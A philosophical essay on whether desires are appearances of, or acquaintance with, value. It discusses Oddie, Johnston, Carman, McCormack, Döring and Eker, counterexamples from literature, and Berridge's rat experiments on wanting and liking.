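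One of Oddie's examples is a parent whose daughter and a stranger are both in severe pain when there is only one dose of morphine. To turn this into a disagreement, suppose that Ana's daughter and Ben's son are in equal pain, and that giving either child the dose would be worth 10 units. Suppose also that how good something looks to a person is its value divided by its distance from them. The numbers are only an illustration, and Oddie proposes no such formula. Ana is at distance 1 from her daughter and 5 from Ben's son, while Ben is at distance 1 from his son and 5 from Ana's daughter. To Ana, treating her daughter looks worth 10 and treating Ben's son looks worth 2. To Ben, the figures are reversed. They want opposite things, although the two outcomes are equally good and neither parent has misjudged a fact. Treating her daughter can look better to Ana without her *believing* that her daughter's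 pain is worse, just as a nearer tree can look taller to her without her believing that it is.

Oddie's answer seems most natural for partiality, but even here someone who connects desire with the good has another option. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, argues that partial attitudes, such as people's special concern for themselves, do not correspond to what is absolutely good and are a species of illusion. The comparison with size doesn't clearly favour either view. A distant tree takes up less of the scene than a nearby bush, but people with normal sight do not usually see the tree as smaller. Ana's preference, by contrast, is supposed to *be* her daughter's relief appearing better than the boy's, although the two are equally good. Oddie can reply that equal goods ought to appear this way from her position. On either view, Ana has to allow for her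 position before she can use her preference as evidence of how the two outcomes compare.

The idea of position explains cruelty less well. Suppose a man wants a stranger to suffer, and the suffering has a value of −10. It looks like −2 at distance 5 and −0.1 at distance 100, but it doesn't look good at any distance. Distance can explain why people are nearly indifferent to the suffering of strangers, but not why anyone is attracted to it. For pure cruelty, Oddie has to use his other answer and say that the desire is wrong.

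Mixed cases are harder for Oddie. Suppose the man enjoys the excitement of an attack but isn't interested in the suffering itself, and that this enjoyment is worth 3. Since the enjoyment is his own, it is at distance 1. The attack then looks worth 3 − 2 = 1 to him, when it is really worth 3 − 10 = −7. By the standard that excused Ana, he experiences everything correctly from his position. Oddie doesn't have to approve of the attack, because the man can still know that it is bad. But to know this from his desires, the man would have to correct for his position.

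When people correct the tree's apparent size for distance, they can pace out the distance and work out how apparent size shrinks with it, both without already knowing how tall the tree is. The equivalents for value are not obvious. If "near" just meant "strongly desired", the correction would be circular, since the strength of Ana's desire would be both what she is correcting and her only measure of how much to correct it. Oddie has acknowledged that talk of distance between a person and a value is somewhat metaphorical.

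One method doesn't seem circular. Ana can ask someone who stands in the same relation to both children, such as a nurse who has met neither of them. The nurse only needs to be equally placed, which depends largely on who is related to whom, and she doesn't need to know in advance how bad either pain is. The attacker could similarly imagine two strangers, one of whom attacks the other for fun, and see whether he still wants the attack to happen. Courts choose judges this way, and the method would correct a good deal of ordinary selfishness.

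However, we have to decide which relations count as positions. Parents want more for their own children, and racists want more for people of their own colour. Oddie would presumably say that the parent is near to what she cares about, while the racist is prejudiced. The method can't establish this, because a nurse with no ties to anyone would disagree with both. To excuse only the parent, we must already know something about value, namely that being someone's parent matters in a way that being the same colour doesn't. The method would also fail if the neutral observers were cruel, as a crowd at a public execution might be.

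Oddie has developed another account of disagreement that does not rely on distance. Philosophers usually take the objects of desire to be states of the world, but he thinks it is at least as natural to take them to be ways for a person to be, such as eating an ice-cream or being in Kyoto. When two skiers each want to win the same race, in a sense they want the same thing, to win it. Likewise, Ana and Ben both want *to have one's child out of pain*, and both may be right that this is good. But the account doesn't determine which child should get the morphine, and the problem about cruelty remains in a new form, since someone still has to explain why *to enjoy an attack* is not a good way to be.

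### How much the arguments support

In 2005, Oddie also gave a shorter argument that desires are appearances of value, based on what he calls the magnetism of the good. When someone desires a thing, it appears to her as something that needs to be pursued. The good just is what needs to be pursued. So when she desires a thing, it seems good to her. In his 2017 chapter, he argues that this inference is fallacious. The morning star appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky, which is also the brightest body in the evening sky, but it doesn't follow that the morning star *appears* to be the brightest body in the evening sky. He could avoid the fallacy by defining the good as what ought to be pursued, but he thinks this definition is implausible.

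Oddie's replacement starts from the common idea that a thing is good if and only if some attitude, which he calls "favouring", is a fitting response to it. Suppose a demon will do something terrible unless people admire him. They ought to admire him, but he still isn't admirable. Oddie concludes that "fitting" can't mean "what one ought to feel", and takes it to mean "accurate". An accurate response has to represent the thing as having the value it has, so favouring something must represent it as good.

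The next step uses an argument from Krister Bykvist. Imagine a world with happy egrets where nobody ever favours anything. This state of affairs has some value, so some degree of favouring must fit it. But if people could favour only what they believed to be the case, anyone who favoured this state would have to believe that nobody favours anything, while favouring something herself. So it must be possible to favour something without believing that it is real. Favouring therefore represents something as good without requiring this belief, and Oddie argues that desire is the simplest candidate for such a representation.

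This argument is more careful than the magnetism argument, but it would not persuade someone who thinks desire is only a motivation. She can deny that fitting attitudes have to be accurate, or that any single attitude fits everything good. Bykvist intended his argument to show that no attitude meets all the conditions. Chappell also doubts that desiring a thing and experiencing it as good always go together, citing Milton's Satan and Shakespeare's Iago (discussed in a later section).

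Together, Oddie's arguments make the appearance thesis a reasonable view of many felt desires, though not of everything people call wanting. The thesis explains why some remarks about value sound odd, and it gives people something to reason from. The case for desires over emotions is weaker. Oddie concedes that his argument about data isn't decisive, because certain emotions could also serve as appearances of value.

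The arguments support the acquaintance thesis less than they support the appearance thesis. The appearance thesis could be true even if nothing were good, so anyone arguing from appearance to acquaintance first has to argue that value exists.

Accuracy would not be enough either. If, by coincidence, it were good for radios to be on, Radiowoman's desire would be accurate, but the demon's interference would still fully explain it. She would be right about radios without being aware of their value. Oddie's answer is that values can cause desires, a claim discussed in a later section. A desire that value had caused in the right way would not be accurate merely by luck. But physicists know about protons through their effects without being acquainted with them, so a defender of acquaintance has to show that the hiker's relation to goodness is closer than a physicist's relation to protons.

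The support a desire gives would also have to change. McCormack counts Oddie among the philosophers who think accurate and mistaken desires give the same kind of support. He compares inconclusive support with seeing a spouse's car in the drive, which makes it likely, but not certain, that the spouse is at home. If the hiker's desire supports her judgement only in this way, she is entitled to conclude that helping is probably good, whereas awareness of its value would settle the question.

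Oddie's idea about position is compatible with the acquaintance thesis and may even support it. Someone who sees a tree from a distance still sees the tree, and Ana could likewise be aware of the goodness of her daughter's relief although her desire is a poor guide to how it compares with the relief of Ben's son. Oddie also remarks that it would be deeply puzzling if people who were acquainted with goodness were systematically indifferent to it. This makes desire a natural place to look for acquaintance with value, since nobody can desire something and be indifferent to it, but it does not show that anyone has such acquaintance.

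## Felt attraction as awareness of value

Oddie's arguments support treating desires as evidence of value. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, goes further and argues that in being attracted to something, a person can be aware of its appeal as directly as she is aware of its shape or colour. He also argues that someone who feels nothing misses something that is there.

The values Johnston has in mind are very specific. General words such as "charming", "banal" and "horrific" each cover many different values, as "red" covers many shades. Someone who has never felt the pull of a particular kind of charm does not know it, just as someone who has never seen cherry red does not know that shade. Johnston illustrates this with the letters of praise he read as chair of his department. A letter that could describe anybody suggests that its writer was never taken with the candidate, while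 a true admirer mentions odd details, even small flaws. Detail may be better evidence of attention than of feeling, since a bored insurance assessor can notice every dent in a car. But Johnston's claim is about seeing charm, and the assessor could list the dents without seeing what is charming about the car.

### Why an urge to turn door knobs makes no sense

Johnston's main argument concerns what he calls the *authority* of affect (feelings of attraction and repulsion). A feeling has authority when it makes a desire or action intelligible to the person who has it, so that the desire or action seems fitting "in a way that silences any demand for justification". For example, the hiker who wants to help the injured man does not wonder why she is kneeling beside him. Authority is different from the power to move people, which a bare urge can also have.

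He compares this with perception. If someone suddenly found himself convinced of what was happening in the next room, without seeming to see or hear anything, his convictions would puzzle him even if they were all true. He would want some reason to trust them, but he would not ask for one if he heard the same events through the wall.

Johnston adapts Quinn's Radio Man example to describe an urge that is the practical counterpart of these convictions. A man feels a strong urge to turn door knobs anticlockwise, although he has no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel in his hand. He turns them and cannot see why. According to Johnston, this is because nothing about turning knobs appeals to the man, so he is not aware of any value in it. A projectivist, who thinks the world contains no value and that we project our feelings onto it, needs a different explanation.

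The projectivist might say that the man does not judge knob-turning to be worthwhile. But people often make sense to themselves when they act against their judgement. Johnston imagines believing that he should put on weight and eat his fifth protein bar of the day, but finding the taste so unappealing that he can't. His leaving the bar is not baffling. The projectivist could reply that the knob-turner sees no good at all in what he does, whereas Johnston at least has his dislike of the taste to go on. So Johnston imagines forcing the bar down. He now believes that eating it is good in one respect, but he may still wonder why he is doing it.

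Johnston thinks that even if the man felt discomfort in having the urge and pleasure in satisfying it, the urge would resemble a compulsion to wash one's hands, which seems senseless even to the person who has it. He says something similar about wolfing down snack cakes out of desperate hunger, but this is less convincing. It makes sense for a starving person to eat, and Johnston grants that wanting to end such hunger is entirely intelligible.

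Another suggestion, based on an idea of Harry Frankfurt's, is that the man does not *want* to have the urge. Against this, Johnston describes an addict who is ruining his life with internet chess. The addict wishes to be rid of his desire to play, but the desire makes sense to him because he is taken with chess. Wanting to have an urge doesn't make it intelligible either. A man with mild Tourette syndrome might come to welcome his urge to shout obscenities in department meetings, because it makes colleagues wary of him, and still find the shouting absurd.

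A lecturer is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time when he begins to hear his own words as if he were overhearing a stranger. The students are enjoying the lecture, he still believes the course is valuable, and he can force himself to finish out of duty. But along with his motivation, he has lost any immediate sense that what he is doing has a point.

Speaks (2006), in *Johnston on perception of values*, describes a reply that combines two of the rejected explanations. Perhaps being attracted to something is just judging it good in some way and taking pleasure in it. A projectivist can accept that people do both. The table applies this proposal to the cases.

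| Case | Judges it good in some way | Takes pleasure in it | Makes sense to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning door knobs | No | No | No |
| Washing hands compulsively | No | Only in the relief | No |
| Forcing down the protein bar | Yes | No | Not fully |
| Finishing the lecture | Yes | No | Not fully |
| Playing chess as an unwilling addict | Presumably | Yes | Yes |

The proposal fits every case, but Johnston tests judgement and pleasure separately, so he does not rule out that the two together are enough. To do that, he would need a case in which someone has both and is still baffled. Suppose the knob-turner comes to believe that the turning is good for his wrists, and also feels relief whenever he does it. The turning might still seem hollow to him. But he takes pleasure in the relief, not the turning, and the projectivist can require pleasure in the thing itself. Wedgwood argues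 more generally that Johnston has not ruled out equally good rival explanations of these facts.

Complete absorption in an activity, which psychologists call "flow", is a better example for Johnston. Someone absorbed in a difficult climb finds it appealing but has no attention left for judging that it is good. The projectivist would have to say that the climber holds this judgement without thinking about it. However, Johnston concedes that a completely corrupted person might experience flow while running a concentration camp, so feeling this way about an activity does not guarantee that it is good in any way.

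The appearance thesis also explains the cases. When the hiker tries to help the unhurt actor, her action makes sense to her. An action therefore seems to be intelligible as long as it *appears* good. Johnston could answer that her desire to relieve the man's pain loses its authority once she learns the truth, and that a consistent projectivist would have to regard all her own desires as lacking authority. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to accept projectivism and go on living as before. But it shows only that people take some things to have value, which projectivists do not deny.

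### From tasting to judging

Johnston's own explanation of authority begins with ordinary perception. His example is a mouthful of calvados, an apple brandy.

1. A person who tastes the calvados is aware of the liquid and of its astringency, in a fully specific form that the word "astringent" describes only roughly.
2. The astringency of this calvados is a *truthmaker* for the judgement that the calvados is astringent. If it exists, the judgement must be true.
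3. By attending, she picks out the liquid and its astringency.
4. She judges that the liquid is astringent in that specific way.
5. Because the judgement does not go beyond what she was aware of, its origin guarantees its truth. It is knowledge, although she did not infer it from anything.

She can also withhold the judgment if she has evidence against it, for example if she has just eaten something that makes everything taste astringent.

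Johnston distinguishes a truth from its truthmaker. Socrates' friends could see the snub shape of his nose, but they could only judge that he was snub-nosed. Johnston therefore treats sensing as a way of knowing that comes before knowing any truth. This is close to Russell's distinction between acquaintance and knowledge of truths, except that Russell denied that we are acquainted with physical objects such as noses.

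Training changes what people can sense. An experienced poker player sees a bluff where a beginner sees a man pushing chips forward, and a chess master may see a forced stalemate that a weaker player has to work out. Johnston thinks that feeling refines the senses too. The master's interest in winning, and in what is strong or beautiful in a position, directs where he looks. If he became thoroughly jaded, he might see just as much for a while, but eventually he would see less. Johnston concludes that people who feel appropriately can sense values as well. A listener who is taken with Yo-Yo Ma's cello playing hears that his tone is ravishing, much as she might hear that it has no vibrato.

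The hiker presumably has a general concern for people in trouble. On Johnston's account, this concern makes the man's grimace stand out to her, and then takes the specific form of a desire to help *him*. This desire is both her awareness of the value of helping and her motive to help, so Johnston doesn't need a separate explanation of why the awareness moves her. The desire can make sense of her action before she has judged that helping is good. Since she has not helped him yet, Johnston also has to extend his account from sensing to correct imagining.

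The chess and poker examples show that people who care about something notice more of what is there, but not that value is there to be noticed. A computer can establish that a stalemate is forced without caring about chess, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a tone is ravishing. Wedgwood suggests more modestly that these feelings may reveal objective values even if people do not literally sense those values. The acquaintance thesis would then not depend on the comparison with taste and hearing, but its defenders would need another account of how the awareness can be direct.

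Vanello (2017), in *Affect, perceptual experience, and disclosure*, raises a different objection. Suppose that Mary, the colour scientist, has read all about double forks in chess but has never seen one. When she first sees one, she learns what a fork looks like and how to spot one, but not what a fork *is*, because she already knew that. Seeing red, by contrast, can plausibly teach her what red is. Vanello argues that Johnston's account makes values like forks, because in both cases a person experiences an arrangement of features *as* something. If so, the hiker's desire would teach her how goodness appears in experience, but nothing about what goodness is.

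Johnston could reply that his specific values are more like shades of colour, since no book could tell Mary exactly how Ma's tone is ravishing. This is plausible for the tone but less so for the goodness of relieving pain, which the hiker could have understood quite well before she met the man. Vanello concludes that anyone who thinks feelings disclose value must explain what kind of property value is, as well as give a theory of experience.

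### Do people project value onto the world?

Projectivists think that there is no such property, and disgust may seem to support their view. Suppose that some of our ancestors felt revulsion at waste and rotting carcasses, and so caught fewer infections and raised more children. The revulsion would have spread because it was useful, and it would have been even more useful if the carcasses had seemed disgusting in themselves. All of this could have happened even if the carcasses were not really disgusting in themselves.

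Johnston doubts that anyone could extend this story to all the specific kinds of disgust, let alone to the banal and the sublime. He adds that a *detectivist*, who thinks that feelings detect values, can tell a similar story, in which carcasses are disgusting whether or not anyone feels disgust, and our ancestors survived because they were sensitive to what is disgusting. The two stories predict the same behaviour, but the original has a slight advantage because the infections alone explain who survived, and the property the detectivist adds makes no further difference to survival. A later section returns to such evolutionary arguments.

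The projectivist can turn this into the principle that we have no reason to believe in values if we can explain all our feelings without them. Johnston replies that this would leave us believing only in whatever is most basic in explanation. We would then have to stop believing that our ancestors lived among other animals, which the story about disgust takes for granted. He is right that the principle is too strong. But a projectivist can explain roughly how a life among animals is made up of more basic things, and it is harder to explain disgustingness in this way.

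She can also point out that an illusion of value moves people just as well as awareness of value would, so their states of mind alone explain why they are moved. Johnston answers that the same reasoning about perception would imply that people have no access to anything outside their own minds, and he rejects the reasoning on that ground.

Creatures also vary in what attracts them. Vultures are drawn to carcasses that repel us, so it seems that we can't all be detecting what is there. Johnston thinks we can, because a single environment may have many qualities and different animals may be attuned to different ones, so vultures may be aware of something that we are not. When applied to people, this reply has the same problem with cruelty as Oddie's idea of position, because Johnston needs a way to distinguish being differently attuned from being mistaken.

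Johnston also argues that projectivists can't explain why some desires seem to call for their own continuation. Experienced target-shooters often wince and miss when they first try to shoot an animal. Someone who feels such revulsion at injuring others wants to avoid injuring them even if she stops minding, and she would want to restore her revulsion if it began to fade. The knob-turner, by contrast, loses nothing if his urge is only to turn knobs while the urge lasts.

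A projectivist can explain the difference by what each person wants. The woman wants others never to come to harm, and keeping her revulsion makes her less likely to harm them. Johnston replies that we could give the knob-turner a similar tendency to preserve his urge, and the tendency would make no more sense to him than the urge does. This is probably true, but it returns the dispute to the question of why some desires make sense and others don't, which the projectivist already had an answer to.

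Johnston's case against projectivism is partly that it is bad to live by. He quotes Martin Buber's memory of sneaking into a stable, aged eleven, to stroke a horse he loved. One day Buber noticed how much fun the stroking was and became conscious of his own hand. The next day the horse did not raise its head to him, and he felt judged. Johnston thinks projectivism would make this shift of attention to oneself permanent, because it treats the appeal of others as an effect on oneself. The story describes a real way to spoil a friendship. But someone who thinks that colours exist only in the mind can still become absorbed in a painting, and a projectivist could presumably keep her attention on the horse. Even if she couldn't, projectivism might still be true.

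### Could value be a disposition?

*Dispositionalism* is a compromise, on which to have a value is to be disposed to produce certain responses in suitable people. On this view, a landscape can be beautiful when nobody is looking at it, but its beauty consists in how it would affect people who looked. Johnston argues that the view is either circular or too weak. The charge of circularity goes as follows:

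1. According to the dispositionalist, a landscape's beauty is its disposition to appear beautiful to suitable people.
2. Suppose that when it appears beautiful, people are aware of the beauty itself.
3. The disposition is then a disposition to make people aware of beauty, so beauty is one of the things that make it up.
4. But the disposition was supposed to *be* beauty.
5. So beauty would be a part of itself, which is impossible.

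The dispositionalist could say instead that people are aware only of a way beauty appears, M, and that beauty is the disposition to appear in that way. Johnston replies by sorting properties into levels. Any property built out of M must be at a higher level than M, whereas a way of appearing is at the same level as the property it presents. If M is at level 1, beauty must be at level 1 because M presents it, and also at level 2 because it is built out of M, but it cannot be at both. Johnston admits that the idea of levels would need a longer defence.

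A dispositionalist can avoid the circle by saying that beautiful things cause a certain feeling, which is not awareness of anything. But then, Johnston argues, calling a landscape beautiful would be like calling a tea pleasantly hallucinogenic. If hemlock tea gave you pleasant visions and gave your friends none, you would conclude that it was hallucinogenic *for you*, not that your friends were missing something in the tea. If a landscape moves you but not your friends, however, you conclude either that you were mistaken, perhaps because you were feeling sentimental, or that they cannot see its beauty.

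In *What's Really Disgusting*, Carman (2009) defends dispositionalism. She argues first that a disposition can be a truthmaker. A carcass is nourishing to vultures but not to us, and this relation is enough to make it true that the carcass nourishes them. Drawing on John McDowell, she adds that whether a thing is disposed to look red does not depend on whether it looks red to a particular person now. Someone who sees the red can therefore be aware of a property that was there before they looked. A dispositionalist could then accept most of what Johnston says about awareness.

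Carman also thinks her view explains disagreement better. If disgustingness were simply in the carcass, the vulture's attraction would suggest that the carcass was intrinsically appealing too. It is simpler to say that the carcass is disposed to disgust humans and to attract vultures. She explains how a person can be wrong by comparing their response with that of standard people in normal conditions. Someone who hears Elgar's cello concerto from a seat beside a distorting loudspeaker may miss its beauty, and a starving castaway may stop finding decay disgusting. She can also answer the comparison with the tea, since a person whose response falls short of the standard really is missing something. But Carman admits that she can't say exactly who counts as standard.

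Carman replies to the charge of circularity that some circles are not vicious, and that a circular account suits properties so closely tied to experience. A circular *explanation* can be useful, because we learn something from hearing that disgusting things are those disposed to disgust us, even if we can't describe disgust without mentioning disgusting things. But Johnston's objection is about what the property is made of, and an informative circle does not answer it. Carman also appeals to *supervenience*, a relation in which things cannot differ in one respect without differing in another. A dispositionalist could limit herself to claiming that things cannot differ in disgustingness unless they differ in how they are disposed to affect us. This claim would escape Johnston's argument, which attacks an identity, but it would leave unexplained what disgustingness is.

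If dispositionalism is true, the hiker may still be acquainted with the value of helping, since acquaintance requires only that its object exist. But value would depend on which people set the standard. If typical people set it and most people became cruel, a stranger's suffering would come to have real appeal, which few realists would accept. The dispositionalist could refer instead to people who respond *well*, but this uses value to explain value and so leaves it largely unexplained.

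### What a mistaken desire is

Johnston accepts that feelings often mislead. When people are in a hurry, slow drivers seem to compete to block the road, and someone who is ashamed may hear a slight where there was none. He therefore needs to say what the hiker was aware of when she wanted to relieve the actor's pain.

Vanello describes an answer Johnston gave about perception in 2004. Someone who sees a pine tree is aware of a tree as having a certain pattern of visible features. Someone who hallucinates a pine tree is aware of the same pattern, but nothing in front of her has it. The experiences seem the same because they share the pattern, although only the first person is aware of a tree. If the same is true of desire, the hiker was aware of a kind of appeal that nothing in her situation had. That would explain why she noticed no difference, but it requires kinds of appeal that can exist,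 or at least be objects of awareness, without belonging to anything.

McCormack thinks that awareness of value supports a judgement conclusively, and argues from the confidence of Ruth, the passenger with aching legs. If someone asks Ruth why she stretched her legs, "I just wanted to" seems a complete answer, and she would be surprised if stretching turned out to be pointless. McCormack thinks her confidence would be strange if her desire had made it only *probable* that she had a reason.

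Philosophers who think that desires create reasons can easily explain Ruth's confidence, since her desire would give her the reason. But their view has odd consequences in other cases. Mark Schroeder accepts that people who want to keep up their iron levels have a tiny reason to eat their own cars. McCormack wants to keep Ruth's certainty while allowing that some desires give no reason. He argues that he can do both if awareness of value settles whether someone has a reason, while an illusion of value only seems to settle it.

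Ruth has presumably stretched aching legs hundreds of times, so she would be just as confident, and just as surprised to be wrong, if she merely had very good evidence. Even so, McCormack is right that the fact that people make mistakes doesn't make all their successes merely probable. Someone with a poor memory often gets names wrong, but when she really remembers a name, she can't be wrong about it. On his view, the capacity to discriminate value is likewise fallible, but the awareness it produces when it works is not.

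The drawback is that a person under an illusion of value may have no way of knowing it. McCormack compares her to a zoo visitor who cannot tell a zebra from a cleverly painted mule. He argues that a visitor who is looking at a zebra can still know that she is, and that someone who is aware of value can likewise know that she is by reflecting on her desire. The person under an illusion will be just as confident, although her desire does not support it. McCormack describes her as "epistemically doomed", because it would also be unreasonable for her to become less confident with no sign that anything was wrong.

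This defence works best if illusions are rare. McCormack holds that knowledge requires favourable surroundings. If half the animals in the zoo were mules painted to look like zebras, a visitor looking at a real zebra would hardly know that it was one. Tiredness, advertising and envy fairly often make people want worthless things, so even a desire that is awareness of value may fail to give knowledge unless the person also knows something about her circumstances and tendencies. McCormack grants that people usually rely on such background knowledge when they tell awareness from illusion.

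McCormack doubts that Johnston would agree that people can recognise their awareness by reflection, since Johnston rejects the same claim about perception. Even without the claim about reflection, Johnston can still say that the hiker knows that helping the injured man is good, because she formed her judgement from its truthmaker. But she need not be able to tell that she knows it. Her desire to help the actor removed her doubts just as completely, so she cannot use a desire's apparent authority to tell which of the two desires was awareness of value.

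Johnston thinks a person has to test her desires through experience and action rather than trust each attraction as it comes, because even accurate desires conflict and nobody could satisfy them all. Her considered beliefs about what is good summarise the results. She should usually follow these beliefs when they conflict with a desire, although their authority comes from earlier desires. Someone who has learned to avoid oysters can still find them delicious, and Johnston thinks she may be partly right about the oysters even when she breaks her own rule and eats them.

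## Wanting without seeing good, and seeing good without wanting

According to the appearance thesis, desiring a thing and its seeming good are the same state. The thesis is therefore false if people can desire something that does not seem good to them in any way, or if something can seem good to them while they have no desire for it. Philosophers have offered examples of both. Defenders usually reply that the person has conflicting desires, has only a bare urge, or believes the thing is good although it doesn't seem good. All of these things happen, but defenders who call a desire a bare urge *because* the person sees no good in its object have only changed what they are willing to call a desire. A principled reply needs independent evidence that the case is as they describe it.

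### Satan, a bad joke and a French film

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan accepts that he will never return to heaven and declares, "Evil, be thou my good." He seems to want evil as such. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined asking him what was good about it, and thought he could answer that choosing evil kept his will free and unsubmissive. David Velleman objected that this makes Satan a lover of the good at heart.

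The poem supports Anscombe. Satan goes on to say that through evil he holds "divided empire with Heaven's King", so power and independence attract him. This reply is principled, because we can ask whether he would still want evil if he could have power and independence without it. A purer Satan would want evil even if it brought him no power, freedom or revenge. Insisting that evil must seem good to him too, since it attracts him, would make the thesis true by definition. It is unclear whether anyone has ever been like this purer Satan.

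Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give a more ordinary example in *Desires without Guises*, their chapter in the collection edited by Lauria and Deonna. At the start of a long business meeting, a woman remembers a joke. She believes that it isn't funny, that it would offend some of her colleagues, and that there is nothing good about telling it, yet she wants to tell it. The example is a problem for the view that desiring something involves *believing* that it is good. It is less of a problem for the appearance thesis, because telling the joke could seem like welcome mischief even to someone who firmly believes that there is nothing good about it.

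Döring and Eker argue against the appearance thesis with the example of Pauline, who loves the cinema but has recently seen several French films that she found pretentious. Critics either love or hate a new French film by an unknown director. Pauline strongly wants to see it and find out whether it is any good, although if it is bad, she will regard even finding out as a waste of time. Döring and Eker conclude that seeing the film doesn't seem good to her, but only uncertain. A defender can reply that it seems good in one respect, since the film might be a masterpiece. Pauline would presumably lose interest if she learned that the film was certainly bad, which independently supports this reply. But the reply weakens the thesis, since a desired thing now has to seem good only in some respect.

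### Sleeping desires and compulsions

People also want things when they are not thinking about them. The hiker presumably wants to live a long and healthy life, and she doesn't stop wanting this when she falls into a dreamless sleep. Döring and Eker call this a *standing* desire. They contrast it with an *occurrent* desire, such as a sudden longing to be with your nieces when you pass two young girls in the street. Nothing seems good to someone who is dreamlessly asleep, so standing desires can't be appearances.

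A defender might say that a standing desire is a disposition for something to seem good, but such a disposition may never show itself. Someone reading at her desk may want to go to the kitchen for coffee in fifteen minutes, and until then the kitchen may not seem good or bad to her. The defender therefore has to limit the thesis to occurrent desires. Döring and Eker regard this as a serious loss, because standing desires explain most of what people do on purpose. They are right that the limited thesis is not a general theory of desire, but the limit does little harm to Oddie's view as a theory of evidence. We don't expect a dormant desire to inform us about value, just as we don't expect to learn a rose's colour with our eyes shut.

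Compulsion is the usual example of a bare urge. Quinn thought that Radio Man's behaviour makes no sense because Radio Man sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Döring and Eker reply that it would be just as bizarre if he believed, or if it seemed to him, that turning on radios was good for its own sake. In their view, he may simply have an absurd goal, and pursuing it still counts as pursuing a goal.

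If he has a compulsion, Döring and Eker explain what is wrong in another way. Desires dispose people to form intentions, make long-term plans and adopt policies. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands may allow extra time for it in the morning, but he treats it as an obstacle rather than a goal. Döring and Eker use this to distinguish desires from urges without mentioning value. It also helps their opponents, who now have a principled reason to call many compulsions bare urges, since they can identify them without first asking whether anything seems good.

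This test does not cover Gosling's reluctant visitor, who forms an intention to see his friend and carries it out. Defenders of the appearance thesis have to exclude him on a different ground, that he lacks a felt desire. His remark that he didn't want to go gives some independent support for this.

### When the good leaves someone cold

Suppose someone thinks how good it would have been if Mozart had lived into his seventies and kept composing. Döring and Eker deny that she can *desire* this, because she knows that nothing she could do would bring it about. She can only wish for it. They say the same of Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who care intensely about the weather but cannot act at all. A defender of the appearance thesis can agree that these are wishes and count wishes as appearances of value. A wish can have the same pull as a desire,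 and the difference seems to lie in what the person believes she can do. (The next section discusses goods that people already have.)

Their other example is Pollyanna, a determined optimist who faces six years in prison after an unfair trial for stealing milk. She manages to see this as good because she will have plenty of time to read, but she surely doesn't want to go. The best reply is that she has conflicting desires. Having time to read seems good to her, and she does want it, but much else about prison repels her. She would take the free time without the prison if someone offered it, which suggests that she wants it.

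Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is a harder case. He says that he cannot endure Othello, but admits that Othello has a "constant, loving, noble nature". He sets out to destroy Othello and has no desire for that nature to flourish. A defender might say that Iago only believes that Othello is noble, as someone might believe a critic about a wine they haven't tasted. But if Iago hates Othello *for* his goodness, that goodness seems to affect him more directly than a secondhand belief would. He says of Cassio, another of his victims, "He hath a daily beauty in his life that makes me ugly." A man who had merely heard that Cassio was admirable would hardly feel ugly beside him. It is less clear that Iago hates Othello for his goodness, since he also resents being passed over for promotion and suspects Othello of sleeping with his wife.

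Envy explains Iago better. An envious man wants some good thing for himself and, because he can't have it, wants the other person to lose it. This fits Oddie's later view that the objects of desire are ways for a person to be. Being noble seems good to Iago, and he wants to be noble, or at least not to be the lesser man. The reply is principled because envy has other signs, such as constantly comparing the other person with oneself.

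It works only for the envious, though. Someone else might admire a mountaineer's courage without wanting to be braver, to climb anything, or to do anything for the mountaineer. Oddie concedes that certain emotions could serve as appearances of value, and if admiration is one of them, a thing can seem good to a person with no corresponding desire. A defender could reply that a thing doesn't seem good in the relevant sense unless it seems worth pursuing, but this would make the thesis true by definition in the cases that threaten it.

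Depression can separate judgement from desire without any envy. Suppose the hiker becomes depressed a year later. She still believes that helping people is good, and remembers wanting to help the man beside the path, but the thought of helping anyone no longer moves her. The natural reply is that she has a belief without an appearance, as Johnston's weary lecturer did. This reply is principled if she also says that the world looks flat to her, because she is then describing how things seem and not only what she does. But suppose she still finds music lovely whenever a friend puts it on, and never feels any desire to put it on herself. The music seems good to her while it plays, yet she doesn't want it beforehand. Döring and Eker also note that Stocker and Velleman use depressed and self-destructive people as examples of the reverse, in which someone wants what they believe is bad in every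 respect. In those cases a defender can sometimes point to a feeling that the harm is deserved.

### Wanting and liking in rats

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades separating what he calls "wanting" and "liking". He measures "liking" in rats by their facial and bodily reactions. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape when they taste something disgusting. He measures "wanting" by what they approach and work for. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence and studied what capacity for reward remains when the brain loses its dopamine. They concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that predicts it. They proposed instead that dopamine gives rewards *incentive salience*, which makes them attractive and worth effort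 to the animal.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts words like "wanting" in quotation marks to refer to core processes that often accompany conscious feelings but can occur without them. A rat that "wants" something may therefore have a felt desire or something more like a bare urge.

One experiment seems to favour the idea that desires detect value. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

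After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that produced a severe appetite for salt, which these rats had never had before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The salt lever attracted the rats the first time it appeared, and they sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The injections did not increase their interest in either of the other levers. When the rats later tasted the salt water again, they showed about 40 times as many signs of "liking" as before. The lever lost much of its attraction once their sodium levels returned to normal.

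The rats had only unpleasant memories of the salt, so remembered pleasure couldn't have drawn them to the lever. Their attraction changed when salt became good for them, before they could find this out by tasting it, which is roughly how a detector of value should behave. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar switch in rats' dopamine neurons, whose activity fell below normal when the rats tasted salt, but rose sharply when they tasted it after losing sodium.

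However, a hormonal mechanism could detect what the body lacks without representing anything as good. The attraction was also misdirected, since the rats gnawed a metal lever that was of no use to them. The experiment doesn't clearly separate wanting from liking either, because over 80% of the rats showed "liking" reactions to the lever before they had tasted the salt again. It separates present wanting from *past* liking, and most defenders of the appearance thesis would accept that those can differ.

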